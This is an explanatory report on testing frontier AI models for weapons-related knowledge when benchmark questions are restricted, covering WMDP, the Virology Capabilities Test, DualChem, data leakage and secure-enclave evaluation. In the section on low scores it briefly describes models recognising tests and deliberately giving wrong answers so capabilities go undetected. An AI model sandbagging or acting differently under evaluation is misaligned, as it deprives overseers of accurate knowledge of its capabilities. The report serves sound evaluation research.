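# Evaluating dangerous knowledge in frontier AI models when the test data are restricted

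## Why tests of dangerous knowledge are kept restricted

A capability evaluation tests an AI model's skills and knowledge, rather than what it tends to say. Most cover ordinary skills like programming or mathematics. Others measure knowledge that could help someone build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, or mount a serious cyberattack. AI companies call these dangerous capability evaluations. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting them (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), notes that they are now a key part of the companies' safety policies and of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

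These tests are usually benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a marking scheme. A recent example is DualChem, the subject of FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems, made DualChem with the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the US government's AI testing centre, formerly the AI Safety Institute. The benchmark has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about thirty leading models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best scored roughly 67%.

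Developers run these tests before release to help decide what safeguards a model needs. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than a hundred experts, reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. One of these models was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Testing found no definitive evidence that it had crossed the company's danger threshold, but Anthropic could not rule out that further testing would find some, so it released the model under stricter protections. When developers add safeguards unless tests can rule out the danger, their decisions depend heavily on the quality of the tests.

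The timing of tests matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies. People can use a closed-weight model only through its developer's service, so the developer can still add a filter or withdraw the model after release.

### Knowing facts and helping a person

A high score on a knowledge test shows that a model can produce correct answers, but not whether those answers would bring a person closer to a weapon. That depends on uplift, which is how much better someone does at a task with the model than without it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful uplift as the added ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already give. Measuring it therefore requires human participants and a comparison with people who have a search engine.

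*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through tasks that together model the making of a virus. All of them had the internet, and about half also had the leading AI models of mid-2025, with safety filters off. Nobody received protocols or coaching. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The same models did very well on written biology tests.

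That result is less reassuring than it looks. The trial had only nine successes in all, too few to show whether AI hindered participants or moderately helped them. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the intermediate steps, and a pooled analysis that the researchers added afterwards estimated a benefit of about 1.4-fold, again with wide uncertainty. Models have improved since, and Bengio and colleagues note that earlier uplift studies quickly went out of date.

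Studies done entirely on computers have had different results. Scale Labs, working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and university researchers, found that non-experts with AI beat trained experts on several biology benchmarks and consistently outperformed people who had only internet search. The two findings are compatible because much of what stops a novice in a laboratory is handling cells and choosing reagents, which a written test does not measure. Some developers acknowledge this limit when they publish their own scores. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives its model's results on a chemistry knowledge test and adds that higher accuracy does not by itself demonstrate "operational chemical-weapons capability".

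Evaluators still rely mainly on knowledge tests because they are cheaper and quicker than a laboratory trial with 153 people.

### Two reasons to hide the questions

Test questions about dangerous knowledge can themselves be dangerous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard", defined in *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom separates several kinds, and a good test on weapons could contain at least three of them. The answer key may hold specific technical data, a question may give away a general idea even with the details left out, and the selection as a whole draws attention to what experts consider important. Someone who wants to do harm faces a huge number of possible routes, most of them useless, and such a list shortens the search. Bostrom argues that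 highlighting a potent fact can raise the risk even when the fact is already in print, so a test isn't necessarily safe to publish just because its contents are already on the internet.

Legal risk is another reason to restrict these tests. Bengio and colleagues warn that researchers who study AI assistance with weapons, or publish their findings, may inadvertently violate national security law or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Many researchers therefore use harmless substitute tasks, such as culturing low-risk bacteria, or proxy benchmarks, which cover less dangerous material but are meant to track knowledge of the dangerous material.

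The other reason to restrict a test, which applies even when its contents are harmless, is to keep it out of training data. Developers train language models on enormous quantities of text, much of it from the web, so a published test can end up in that text. A model trained on the questions and answers can score well from memory.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measured how much of existing tests four publicly available base models (models fresh from their first round of training) could reproduce. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one new question from a test, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including the answer, and no part of it had been in the input. By this strict rule, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base,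 from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a well-known programming test, and 34.6% of GPQA-Main, a set of hard science questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval and none of GPQA-Main. When the researchers marked every leaked question wrong, ERNIE's average over twenty tests fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and it dropped from first to last among the four models.

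That correction can understate the model's ability, since the model might have solved some of the leaked questions unaided, or overstate it, since a model can memorise a question without reciting it. The twenty general tests covered code, mathematics, science and common knowledge, but a model can memorise leaked questions on any subject.

If a test of dangerous knowledge leaks, its scores can become misleadingly high or low. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) observes that contamination can inflate apparent capability. That would raise a false alarm. A misleadingly low score is more worrying. A developer who has the exact questions could train a model to refuse them or answer them badly while leaving related knowledge intact, so the score would fall but the model would be just as dangerous. If the leaked test is itself hazardous, training on it also teaches the model the answers.

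The two reasons call for different precautions. To contain an information hazard, a tester must keep the questions from the public, but the developer's own biosecurity staff may well see them. To prevent leakage, the tester must keep them from whoever trains the model. A developer that writes a secret test and runs it on its own model has contained the hazard, but outsiders must still trust its claim that the questions played no part in training. An outside tester can keep a held-out set of questions that nobody else sees. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, and that the key with DualChem was to use questions that were new to every model.

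Testers may also keep more of their questions secret as models improve. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many tasks in existing biology benchmarks are no longer informative about progress, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that the researchers think bear on real-world risk. If they are right, testers will increasingly need to rely on the questions they are least willing to publish.

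### Grades of restriction

"Secret" covers a range of arrangements, and they differ mainly in who is able to check the result.

| Grade | Who may see the questions | Who can check a result |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Anyone who can run the model |
| Gated | Applicants whom the test's owner has vetted | Those applicants |
| Held by one tester | The developer, company or institute that owns the test | That tester, and anyone it chooses to let in |
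| Controlled but unclassified | People whom a government approves under its handling rules | Officials and approved outsiders |
| Classified | People with a security clearance and a need to know | Cleared staff and contractors |

The best-known public test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. The Beam scores come from its chemistry questions. Anyone who doubts a WMDP score can run the questions again.

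Restricting access often begins with a review of how much to release. In *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*, the Frontier Model Forum describes a set of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats that needed an information hazard review before publication. The Forum is an association of leading AI developers, so its members have an interest in how much is released.

Tests held by a single organization vary a good deal in independence. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists private evaluations of workflows that map directly to harmful biological agents, or to deliberate stand-ins for them. Meta set these questions for its own model. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency that houses CAISI, has a platform that grades models on exclusive data, as Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. Both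 tests are closed to outsiders, but NIST has no model of its own to sell.

Governments add two further grades of restriction. The United States often uses the label "sensitive but unclassified" for scientific information too hazardous to circulate freely, according to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018). Formal classification is the stricter grade. *Executive Order 14409* (2026), in the Federal Register, directs US agencies to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models.

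A model's score on a restricted test can be shared more widely than the questions. In its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, the Frontier Model Forum would limit private datasets to developers, evaluators and national security bodies, but it generally recommends that a public report give the model's accuracy and one example question with any hazardous detail removed.

### What a low score can mean

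A developer's model may do badly on a secret biology test because it doesn't know the material, because it knows the material but declines to answer, or because the tester failed to draw the knowledge out. McCaslin and colleagues complain that published reports often leave readers unable to tell which explanation applies.

Suppression refers to measures meant to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model's answers. With refusal, the model or a filter around it declines to answer, which leaves any knowledge the model has in place. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows certain knowledge, but testers have to investigate how much it retains. Pretraining data filtering removes certain material before training starts, to try to keep the model from learning it.

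When a model scores low because it refuses to answer, the score measures its safeguards rather than its knowledge. McCaslin and colleagues note that reporting only such scores can make a model look less dangerous than it would be once users got around those safeguards. To avoid this, evaluators can test a version of the model without refusal training or filters. Refusal is also an unreliable barrier. Models that recognised a DualChem question as potentially harmful still answered it in most cases, and Scale Labs found that refusals did not appear to meaningfully limit novices' access to most of the relevant information. Users can also remove many of the safeguards from an open-weight model.

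When a test fails to draw out what a model knows, the failure is harder to spot because the answers don't reveal it. A terse prompt, a single attempt or a lack of tools can lower a score. Bengio and colleagues report that outside groups added scaffolding, which is software that lets a model plan, use tools and try again, and obtained greater cyber capabilities from some models than the pre-release tests had found. They also warn that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release. If a model deliberately gave wrong answers, evaluators could not tell from those answers that it knew the right ones.

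### Trusting a test that one cannot see

Each of these doubts would be easier to settle if readers could see the questions and check whether they were hard enough, whether they had already appeared online, and whether the marking was fair. But the people asked to trust the result (customers, legislators, other governments, the public) usually cannot see the test.

In biology, secrecy has already made it harder for outside researchers to find an error. Lewis and colleagues recount that in 2013 researchers announced a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. With the journal's agreement, they withheld its genetic sequence for fear of misuse, which limited the number of groups able to work on a treatment. When other laboratories obtained the bacterium, their tests contradicted the original findings about how new the toxin was and whether existing antitoxins worked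 against it.

American testing of AI models now raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. Under the 2026 order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross the classified cyber threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside expert in a position to catch mistakes. It proposes federally funded research centres as independent assessors, since several already have secure facilities and work with the agencies concerned. The order also called for a voluntary testing framework. The White House announced in August that the framework was final but released neither the document nor the testing metrics, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). The nonprofit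 Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

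## Choosing between public, gated and secret test questions

An evaluator who wants to test a model for dangerous knowledge first has to decide who may see the questions. The owner of a secret test can publish it later but cannot undo publication. Writers of public questions also have to leave out the most hazardous material, so the model's score does not measure its knowledge of that material.

WMDP is public, the Virology Capabilities Test (2025) is gated, and DualChem (October 2026) is held out. Staff from the Center for AI Safety (a research nonprofit), SecureBio and Scale AI worked on WMDP. SecureBio and the Center then made the virology test, and Scale made DualChem. If these groups all overlook the same way AI might help an attacker, comparing their tests may not reveal the gap.

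### A public test made from safer material

In early 2024, developers kept many of their tests for dangerous knowledge private. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, objected that this held back research on measuring and reducing the danger. They also pointed out that each private test covered only a few routes to harm, so a model with a low score might still help with others. They built a public multiple-choice test instead, with four options per question, at a cost of more than $200,000. The peer-reviewed version of the paper has 3,668 questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Another version gives a total of 4,157, so anyone comparing early scores should check which set they came from.

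Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions. They began with threat models, which describe the stages of an attack, and wrote questions about what an attacker would need to know. To decide what was safe to include, they sorted knowledge into three levels. General science is harmless and worth keeping in a model. Direct knowledge of weapons is too dangerous for a public test. WMDP covers the level between these two, which is knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, is closely related to it, or forms one component of it. In cybersecurity, for example, the questions deal with separate parts of an attack. At least two experts from different organizations checked every question for quality.

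The authors then screened the questions for hazardous content. They immediately removed any question that experts flagged as sensitive. Most of the concerns involved biology and chemistry, so two more experts judged each question in those subjects. Outside lawyers helped assess the test against US export controls, which restrict the sharing of some technical information.

Even so, part of the project is restricted. It includes a collection of 24,453 biology papers, among them those behind the test questions, meant to help researchers remove dangerous knowledge from models. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have to apply for this collection. The papers came from PubMed, a public database, so the restriction mainly hides which ones were selected. On Bostrom's account, such a selection can itself be a hazard.

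WMDP became the standard test largely because anyone could run it. A computer can mark it, and it gave researchers working on unlearning a shared score to lower. O'Brien and colleagues describe the biology part as widely used for testing safeguards. Anyone can install the whole benchmark from Inspect Evals, the UK government's public library of evaluations, which lists it on its *WMDP* page.

### What a WMDP score implies about the withheld material

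Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but that a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires.

A low score on the public questions suggests that a model lacks the withheld knowledge only if the two kinds of knowledge go together. To test this assumption, the benchmark's developers used 122 biology questions that they had removed during screening as too sensitive to publish. They gave the public and private biology questions to Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, before and after applying an unlearning method. Its score on the public questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Its score on the private questions was similar to its public score both times. The method had not trained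 on the test questions, so the fall on the private set supports the assumption.

It is also weak evidence, since it comes from one small model and one unlearning method. With only 122 questions, each private score is uncertain by about eight points either way. The private questions had the same origin and format as the public ones, so a model could do equally well on both for reasons unrelated to biology. They were also not the most dangerous material, because they were drafted for a test intended for publication.

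A developer can train a model specifically to fail WMDP, so a low score is more reassuring when the developer has not used the benchmark, or similar material, as a training target.

### Scoring well without knowing biology

O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford needed a trustworthy biology score for an experiment on filtering training data. They found that always picking the longest answer to WMDP's biology questions scores 46%, probably because question writers add qualifications to make the correct option strictly true but don't add them to the wrong ones.

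The chance-corrected score makes it easier to see how much this matters. It rescales accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect paper scores 1:

chance-corrected score = (accuracy − guess rate) / (1 − guess rate)

On a test with four options, the guess rate is 0.25, so the longest-answer rule scores (0.46 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.21 / 0.75 = 0.28. A rule that uses no biology thus gets 28% of the way from guessing to a perfect score.

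Models can find subtler patterns than length. O'Brien and colleagues gave three open-weight models the answer options without the questions, and the models scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1%. They might have memorised the test, but the highest-scoring one, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, has a reported training cutoff of December 2023, three months before WMDP's release. All three models picked the right option on 405 of the 1,273 questions. If they had guessed independently, that would have happened on about 20.

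The researchers responded with two cleaned subsets. One drops the 405 questions, which leaves 868. The other uses a format in which the model is shown each answer separately. The researchers measure the probability the model assigns to each answer, adjust for length, and count the most probable one as its choice. This cannot work for questions that require comparing the options, such as those that include "all of the above", so they removed 197 of these, leaving 1,076 in the subset.

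The effect on scores is large. The table gives results for a model that O'Brien and colleagues trained themselves, without filtering out any biology.

| WMDP biology questions | Number | Accuracy | Chance-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,273 | 52.8% | 0.37 |
| Answerable from the options alone | 405 | 73.3% | 0.64 |
| Those 405 removed | 868 | 43.2% | 0.24 |
| Each answer judged separately | 1,076 | 36.3% | 0.15 |

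Better-known models showed the same pattern. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored about 26 percentage points lower when the researchers judged each answer separately than on the full test.

Treating the lower figures as the true ones would be a mistake. A model that knows biology can sometimes recognise the one correct statement among four without reading the question, so the 868-question subset probably excludes some fair questions. Judging each answer separately also makes the task harder for reasons that have little to do with knowledge. The subsets are most useful for comparing models, or versions of one model, on identical questions. Both cover only biology, so they don't help interpret the chemistry or cybersecurity scores.

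Chance correction has a limit too, because it assumes that a model without the knowledge picks at random. A model that always picked the longest answer would score 46%. Measured from that floor, the model in the table, at 52.8%, has covered only about 13% of the distance to a perfect score. An evaluator should therefore report the scores of simple rules like this one alongside the guess rate.

Such flaws also turn up in tests on harmless subjects. Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Know2Guess*, built a general-knowledge test that includes questions with no supported answer, to see whether models would admit ignorance. They then trained a simple program to pick out the unanswerable questions using only patterns of words and letters. It did so almost perfectly, scoring 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Meng and colleagues found and reported this flaw in their own test.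 People outside the original team found WMDP's flaws, and they could do so only because the questions were public. A secret test may well contain similar flaws, but only its owner can look for them.

### A gated test of laboratory troubleshooting

WMDP mostly tests whether a model knows facts. The Virology Capabilities Test checks whether it can work out why an experiment failed and what to do next, which is closer to laboratory work. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, written by the test's makers, argues that the knowledge this takes often passes between colleagues in lab meetings and corridors and rarely appears in textbooks.

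SecureBio recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and the average was nearly six years. The 68 contributors submitted more than 500 problems from their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed and edited each problem without knowing who had written it. SecureBio then gave the questions to non-experts with web search and dropped those the non-experts could answer. Of the 322 remaining questions, 221 include an image. Evaluators can use the questions in open-ended or multiple-choice form.

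Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on sets of questions matched to the areas they had named as their strengths, even with internet access, according to a short announcement, *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on their own sets. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%, and an October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6%. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median expert, but nobody could know this until the test existed, more than a year later.

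The expert average of 22.1% would be worse than guessing on a four-choice test like WMDP, so raw percentages from the two tests are not comparable. The low score also means that specialists usually disagreed with the answer key in their own fields. Each answer represents the consensus of a few virologists, and SecureBio suggests that models do well because they have absorbed the views of many experts. That is plausible, but some of the answers may also be debatable. SecureBio noticed a few cases where models consistently disagreed with the key, and most readers cannot examine those questions to judge whether the key is correct.

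The questions are shared largely within the industry. TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development* quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which describes the test as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum". SecureBio also runs it on new models before their release. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* lists it among the three benchmarks that appear most often in AI developers' published biology evaluations. By Epoch AI's count, benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations of biological risk, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

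This arrangement allows several companies to report results on the same questions, but it also gives copies to the organizations that train the models. Nothing suggests that the questions have reached a training team, but outsiders have to rely on the developers' assurances.

Scores have kept rising. TakeoverBench lists Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, at 48%. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of about 54% for that OpenAI model when it worked without Codex, the company's software for running the model as an agent. In another pre-release assessment, one model beat every other that SecureBio had tested. With 322 questions, each score is uncertain by about five points either way, so the gap between 48% and 54% is weak evidence of a real difference by itself. The rise from roughly 34% to 54% is much larger than chance would produce.

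Refusals complicate such comparisons. On two related SecureBio tests, covering pathology and molecular biology, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 declined to answer between 35% and 90% of the questions, and SecureBio compared models on the questions they answered. This is fairer than marking every refusal wrong, but a model may refuse the harder or more sensitive questions more often, which would inflate its score. For GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio also had a version without safeguards, which avoids the problem.

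Even with gated access, the virology test leaves out a small part of the field as too hazardous, and it covers only standard techniques that laboratories use daily for beneficial research. SecureBio says the test does not measure how hazardous a model is, so it is a proxy like WMDP, though for practical skill.

### A held-out test of ambiguous questions

Scale restricts DualChem further by keeping its 600 questions out of general circulation. Scale told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry as the subject. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that specialists in CAISI and elsewhere in the US government advised on the test's scope and question categories. Experts selected the questions, which cover areas such as molecular design and synthesis, and reviewers with doctoral-level training checked them.

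Scale says that earlier benchmarks focused on openly harmful requests. DualChem's questions might come from a legitimate chemist or from someone planning harm, so the researchers could examine both whether a model answers correctly and whether it recognises that the answer could be misused.

The question format affects how impressive the accuracy scores are. If each question had four options, correcting for guessing would turn the average of about 50% into 0.33 and the best score of about 67% into 0.56, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the models had to write their own answers, guessing would hardly help and the raw percentages would need no correction.

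The models tended to answer questions they had themselves flagged as dual-use, and their judgement failed in other ways too. Their ratings of how serious a question was often differed from those of the experts. The researchers had also expected models to refuse more often when they saw high risk and little benefit, and to answer more readily when they saw the reverse, but Sehwag, Scale's research lead on the project, told FedScoop that they found no such relationship. A model's ability to label a question as risky is weak evidence that it will act on the label. The finding is convenient for measuring knowledge, because if models answer most of the questions, refusals probably do not lower the accuracy figures much.

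Because DualChem's data are held out, a high score is unlikely to come from memory. But outsiders cannot audit DualChem in the way that exposed the longest-answer rule in WMDP. Scale both made the test and reported the results, and it has a commercial interest in the method. Its policy chief told FedScoop that the company could easily build more such tests in any field the government cares about. Review by CAISSI's own specialists would answer part of this concern, provided they examine the questions and marking as well as the topics.

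### Weighing the options

The designs compare roughly as follows. The last row describes a test with a published part and a hidden part.

| Design | Hazard from the questions | Risk of leakage | Who can repeat the result | Closeness to the real threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public (WMDP) | Low, after screening | High | Anyone | Facts related to the dangerous material |
| Gated (Virology Capabilities Test) | Limited by exclusions and vetting | Moderate, since developers hold copies | Approved holders | Practical skills, using standard methods |
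| Held out (DualChem) | Contained while the owner keeps control | Low at first, rising with use | The owner and those it admits | Realistic but ambiguous requests |
| Paired | Depends on the hidden part | High for the public part, low for the hidden part | Anyone, for the public part | The hidden part can come closer |

Keeping test questions secret lets evaluators ask more dangerous ones, but it doesn't make a test realistic. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, recommends examining how a model changes a credible path to harm. Evaluators should specify who the attacker is, what tools the attacker already has, and which obstacle the model removes. By this standard, the most valuable feature of the Virology Capabilities Test may be that its developers dropped questions a non-expert could answer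 by searching the web. The remaining questions come closer to testing for help that an attacker could not easily get elsewhere. An evaluator could apply the same filter to a public test.

Test questions can also become less informative with age. Ellison and colleagues used item response theory to find that many biology tasks no longer give evaluators much information. This statistical method uses many models' answers to estimate how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. The owner of a gated or secret test could use the method to decide which questions to retire, and could then publish the harmless ones so that outsiders could at least judge the test's style and quality.

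Combining a public set with a hidden one keeps some of the advantages of each, but how to build the pair depends on its purpose. To detect leakage, the two sets should be as alike as possible. The simplest method is to write one pool of questions, split it at random and publish half. A model that later does much better on the published half has probably seen it in training. The sets need to be fairly large, because even with 600 questions in each half, a gap of up to about six points could be chance. Meng and colleagues note that no one can prove a public test is absent from all training data, and comparing it with a matching hidden set is one of the few ways to find out whether leakage has raised scores.

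To check whether public questions are a good proxy for dangerous knowledge, evaluators should use hidden questions that are more dangerous than the public ones, as WMDP's 122 were. This makes a gap between the two scores harder to interpret. The model may have memorised the public questions, the hidden ones may be more difficult, or knowledge of the public material may not predict knowledge of the hidden material. Testing a model that finished training before the public set appeared rules out memorisation. Testing many models of different strengths would show whether those that do better on the public set also do better on the hidden one. Li and colleagues tested only one model, so their experiment could not establish this.

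Hidden questions also become less secret with use. To test a closed-weight model, an evaluator normally has to send the questions through the developer's service, where the developer may be able to record them.

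## Running a test when neither side can show everything

An outside evaluator testing a closed-weight model wants to keep the questions from the developer, and the developer wants to keep the model from the evaluator. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this a mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs information that the other wants to keep private. The developer's secrets include the model's weights (its trained parameters), the model's design, and training data that may contain users' private content. Sharing that content with an outsider could also break data protection law. The evaluator's secrets are the questions, the answer key and sometimes the marking method.

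The developer usually has more bargaining power than the evaluator. Most outside testing is voluntary, so a developer that dislikes an evaluator's terms can refuse. Developers also decide who gets access and in what form, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out, and researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats.

### Testing through the developer's service

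Outside evaluators most often test a model through the developer's programming interface (API), sometimes before the model's release and with higher usage limits than customers get. The developer keeps the weights and the evaluator keeps the answer key, but the developer may be able to record the questions and the model's answers.

Some developers offer certain customers "zero data retention", a promise not to keep what those customers send. Bucknall and colleagues say it is unclear whether evaluators get this option, or whether anyone could verify that a developer kept the promise. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), who work at Google, are more confident. They write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that no-logging rules and contracts have long kept outside test prompts confidential, but even if they are right, an evaluator has to take it on trust.

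The makers of ARC-AGI, a test built from visual puzzles, dealt with this by keeping two hidden sets of puzzles. They tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set, accepting that its puzzles might leak through commercial APIs, and held back the fully private set. This protects the private set, but nobody learns how the leading closed models would do on it.

### Letting the developer run the questions

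An evaluator can also give the developer the questions and let it run the test, which is how AI companies use the Virology Capabilities Test. The developer's staff know the model best, so they may get it to show more of what it knows. After the evaluation group now called METR audited one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their approach in advance.

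The drawback is that the developer sees every question, chooses the settings and reports the result. An evaluator who keeps the answer key and marks the responses still has some control, but a company with good biologists could write its own key.

Evaluators can rely less on the developer's account by working inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes controls the developer might impose, including company-managed devices, activity logs and limits on taking copies off site. It warns that too much control over the evaluators' notes could undermine their independence. Evaluators may see more of the model by working on site, but any test they run on the developer's machines again exposes the questions to the developer.

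### Moving the model to the evaluator

The questions are safest when the evaluator runs the model on its own computers. This is easy with an open-weight model, but the developer of a closed-weight model would have to send the weights, its most valuable asset, to another organization, where someone might steal them. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's unencrypted weights to protect a benchmark. A US government test of nuclear knowledge came close to this arrangement by running the model in a Top Secret cloud.

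### Meeting inside protected hardware

A secure enclave is a protected environment on a computer in which the chip encrypts everything held in memory, so that even the owner of the machine should not be able to read it. A test in an enclave has four main steps:

1. The enclave starts and the chip computes a hash of the software it has loaded. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The chip signs the hash with a key that derives from a secret number built in at the factory.
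2. The evaluator and the developer each check the signed hash against the software they agreed to use.
3. The developer sends in the weights and the evaluator sends in the questions, both over encrypted connections.
4. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down, which destroys the key to its memory.

Both sides may also want to hide some of their code, and hidden code could copy the other side's secrets out of the enclave. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code if those parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out. Software inside the enclave checks this, so neither side has to read the hidden lines.

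OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes privacy software, tried an early version in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, explains that the trial used public stand-ins for both secrets. GPT-2, an old public model, replaced Anthropic's model, and five rows of a public biology dataset replaced the institute's questions. The researcher wrote the test code using mock versions of the model and the data, both organizations reviewed and approved it, and the enclave ran it. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the data and running the model took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. The researcher could see GPT-2's full design, which a company would be unlikely to accept for a commercial model.

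Google and its partners ran the first test in which both sides had real secrets to protect, and announced it in August 2026. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark owned by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the model's responses, which its own staff then judged. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own private prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google saw neither the prompts nor the responses, and the evaluators did not see the model's weights.

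Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the protection had gaps. Some of Google's code went unchecked because rebuilding the model's software from open-source parts would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also could not reproduce every part of the operating system, and Google's own services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running.

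An enclave's protection depends on the cloud provider and the chip maker not working together against its users. In this pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the developer under test. The setup made it much less likely that prompts would accidentally end up in training data, but an evaluator who suspected Google of cheating would still have had to trust it at several points. Using another company's cloud would remove some of that dependence.

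Neither pilot measured dangerous knowledge in a leading model. Some of the AILuminate prompts concerned chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, but the evaluators judged whether the responses broke safety criteria, not how much dangerous knowledge the model had. The pilot also ran on a single graphics processor. The largest models need many processors, and the timing of messages between processors could reveal details of a model's design. Enclaves slow the computation by less than 5%, so the larger obstacles for now are engineering, legal agreements and code review.

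### Publishing questions with scrambled answers

Cryptography can also hide the answer key without special hardware. In *Hashmarks*, Bricman (2023) proposed publishing the questions with only hashes of the correct answers. Experts write questions, hash their answers and send the questions and hashes to an auditor, who never sees a readable answer key. The auditor passes each question to the other experts and keeps it only if enough of them reply and the hashed answers match. Anyone can then hash a model's answer and check whether it matches the published hash.

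The method suits only questions with one short, exact answer, because a single different character produces a completely different hash. The answer must also be hard to guess, since an attacker could hash every plausible candidate and look for a match. Bricman suggests a deliberately slow hash that takes about a minute on one processor core. At that speed, hashing 10,000 candidates would take about a week on one core but ten minutes on a thousand cores. A multiple-choice question with four options would take at most four minutes on one core. Bricman acknowledges that a model that usually gets the answer wrong could still help an attacker by ranking the most likely candidates.

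Hashmarks is still a proposal. It would let anyone repeat a test without receiving the answers, but the questions would be public. According to Bostrom, a question can be hazardous even without its answer. Developers could also train their models on the topics the questions cover.

The table compares the arrangements. "Logs" means the records of what happened during the test.

| Arrangement | Questions | Model's answers | Answer key | Weights | Logs |
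|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator uses the developer's service | Evaluator; developer could look | Evaluator; developer could look | Evaluator | Developer | Developer, plus the evaluator's own records |
| Developer runs the questions | Both | Both, if the developer shares them | Evaluator, or both if the developer marks | Developer | Developer |
| Model moves to the evaluator's site | Evaluator | Evaluator | Evaluator | Both | Evaluator |
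| Enclave, working as designed | Evaluator | Whoever the two sides agree on | Evaluator | Developer | Both see the steps taken, but not the secret contents |
| Hashmarks (proposal) | Everyone | Whoever runs the model | The experts, each for the questions they answered | Developer | Whoever runs the model |

### A neutral host

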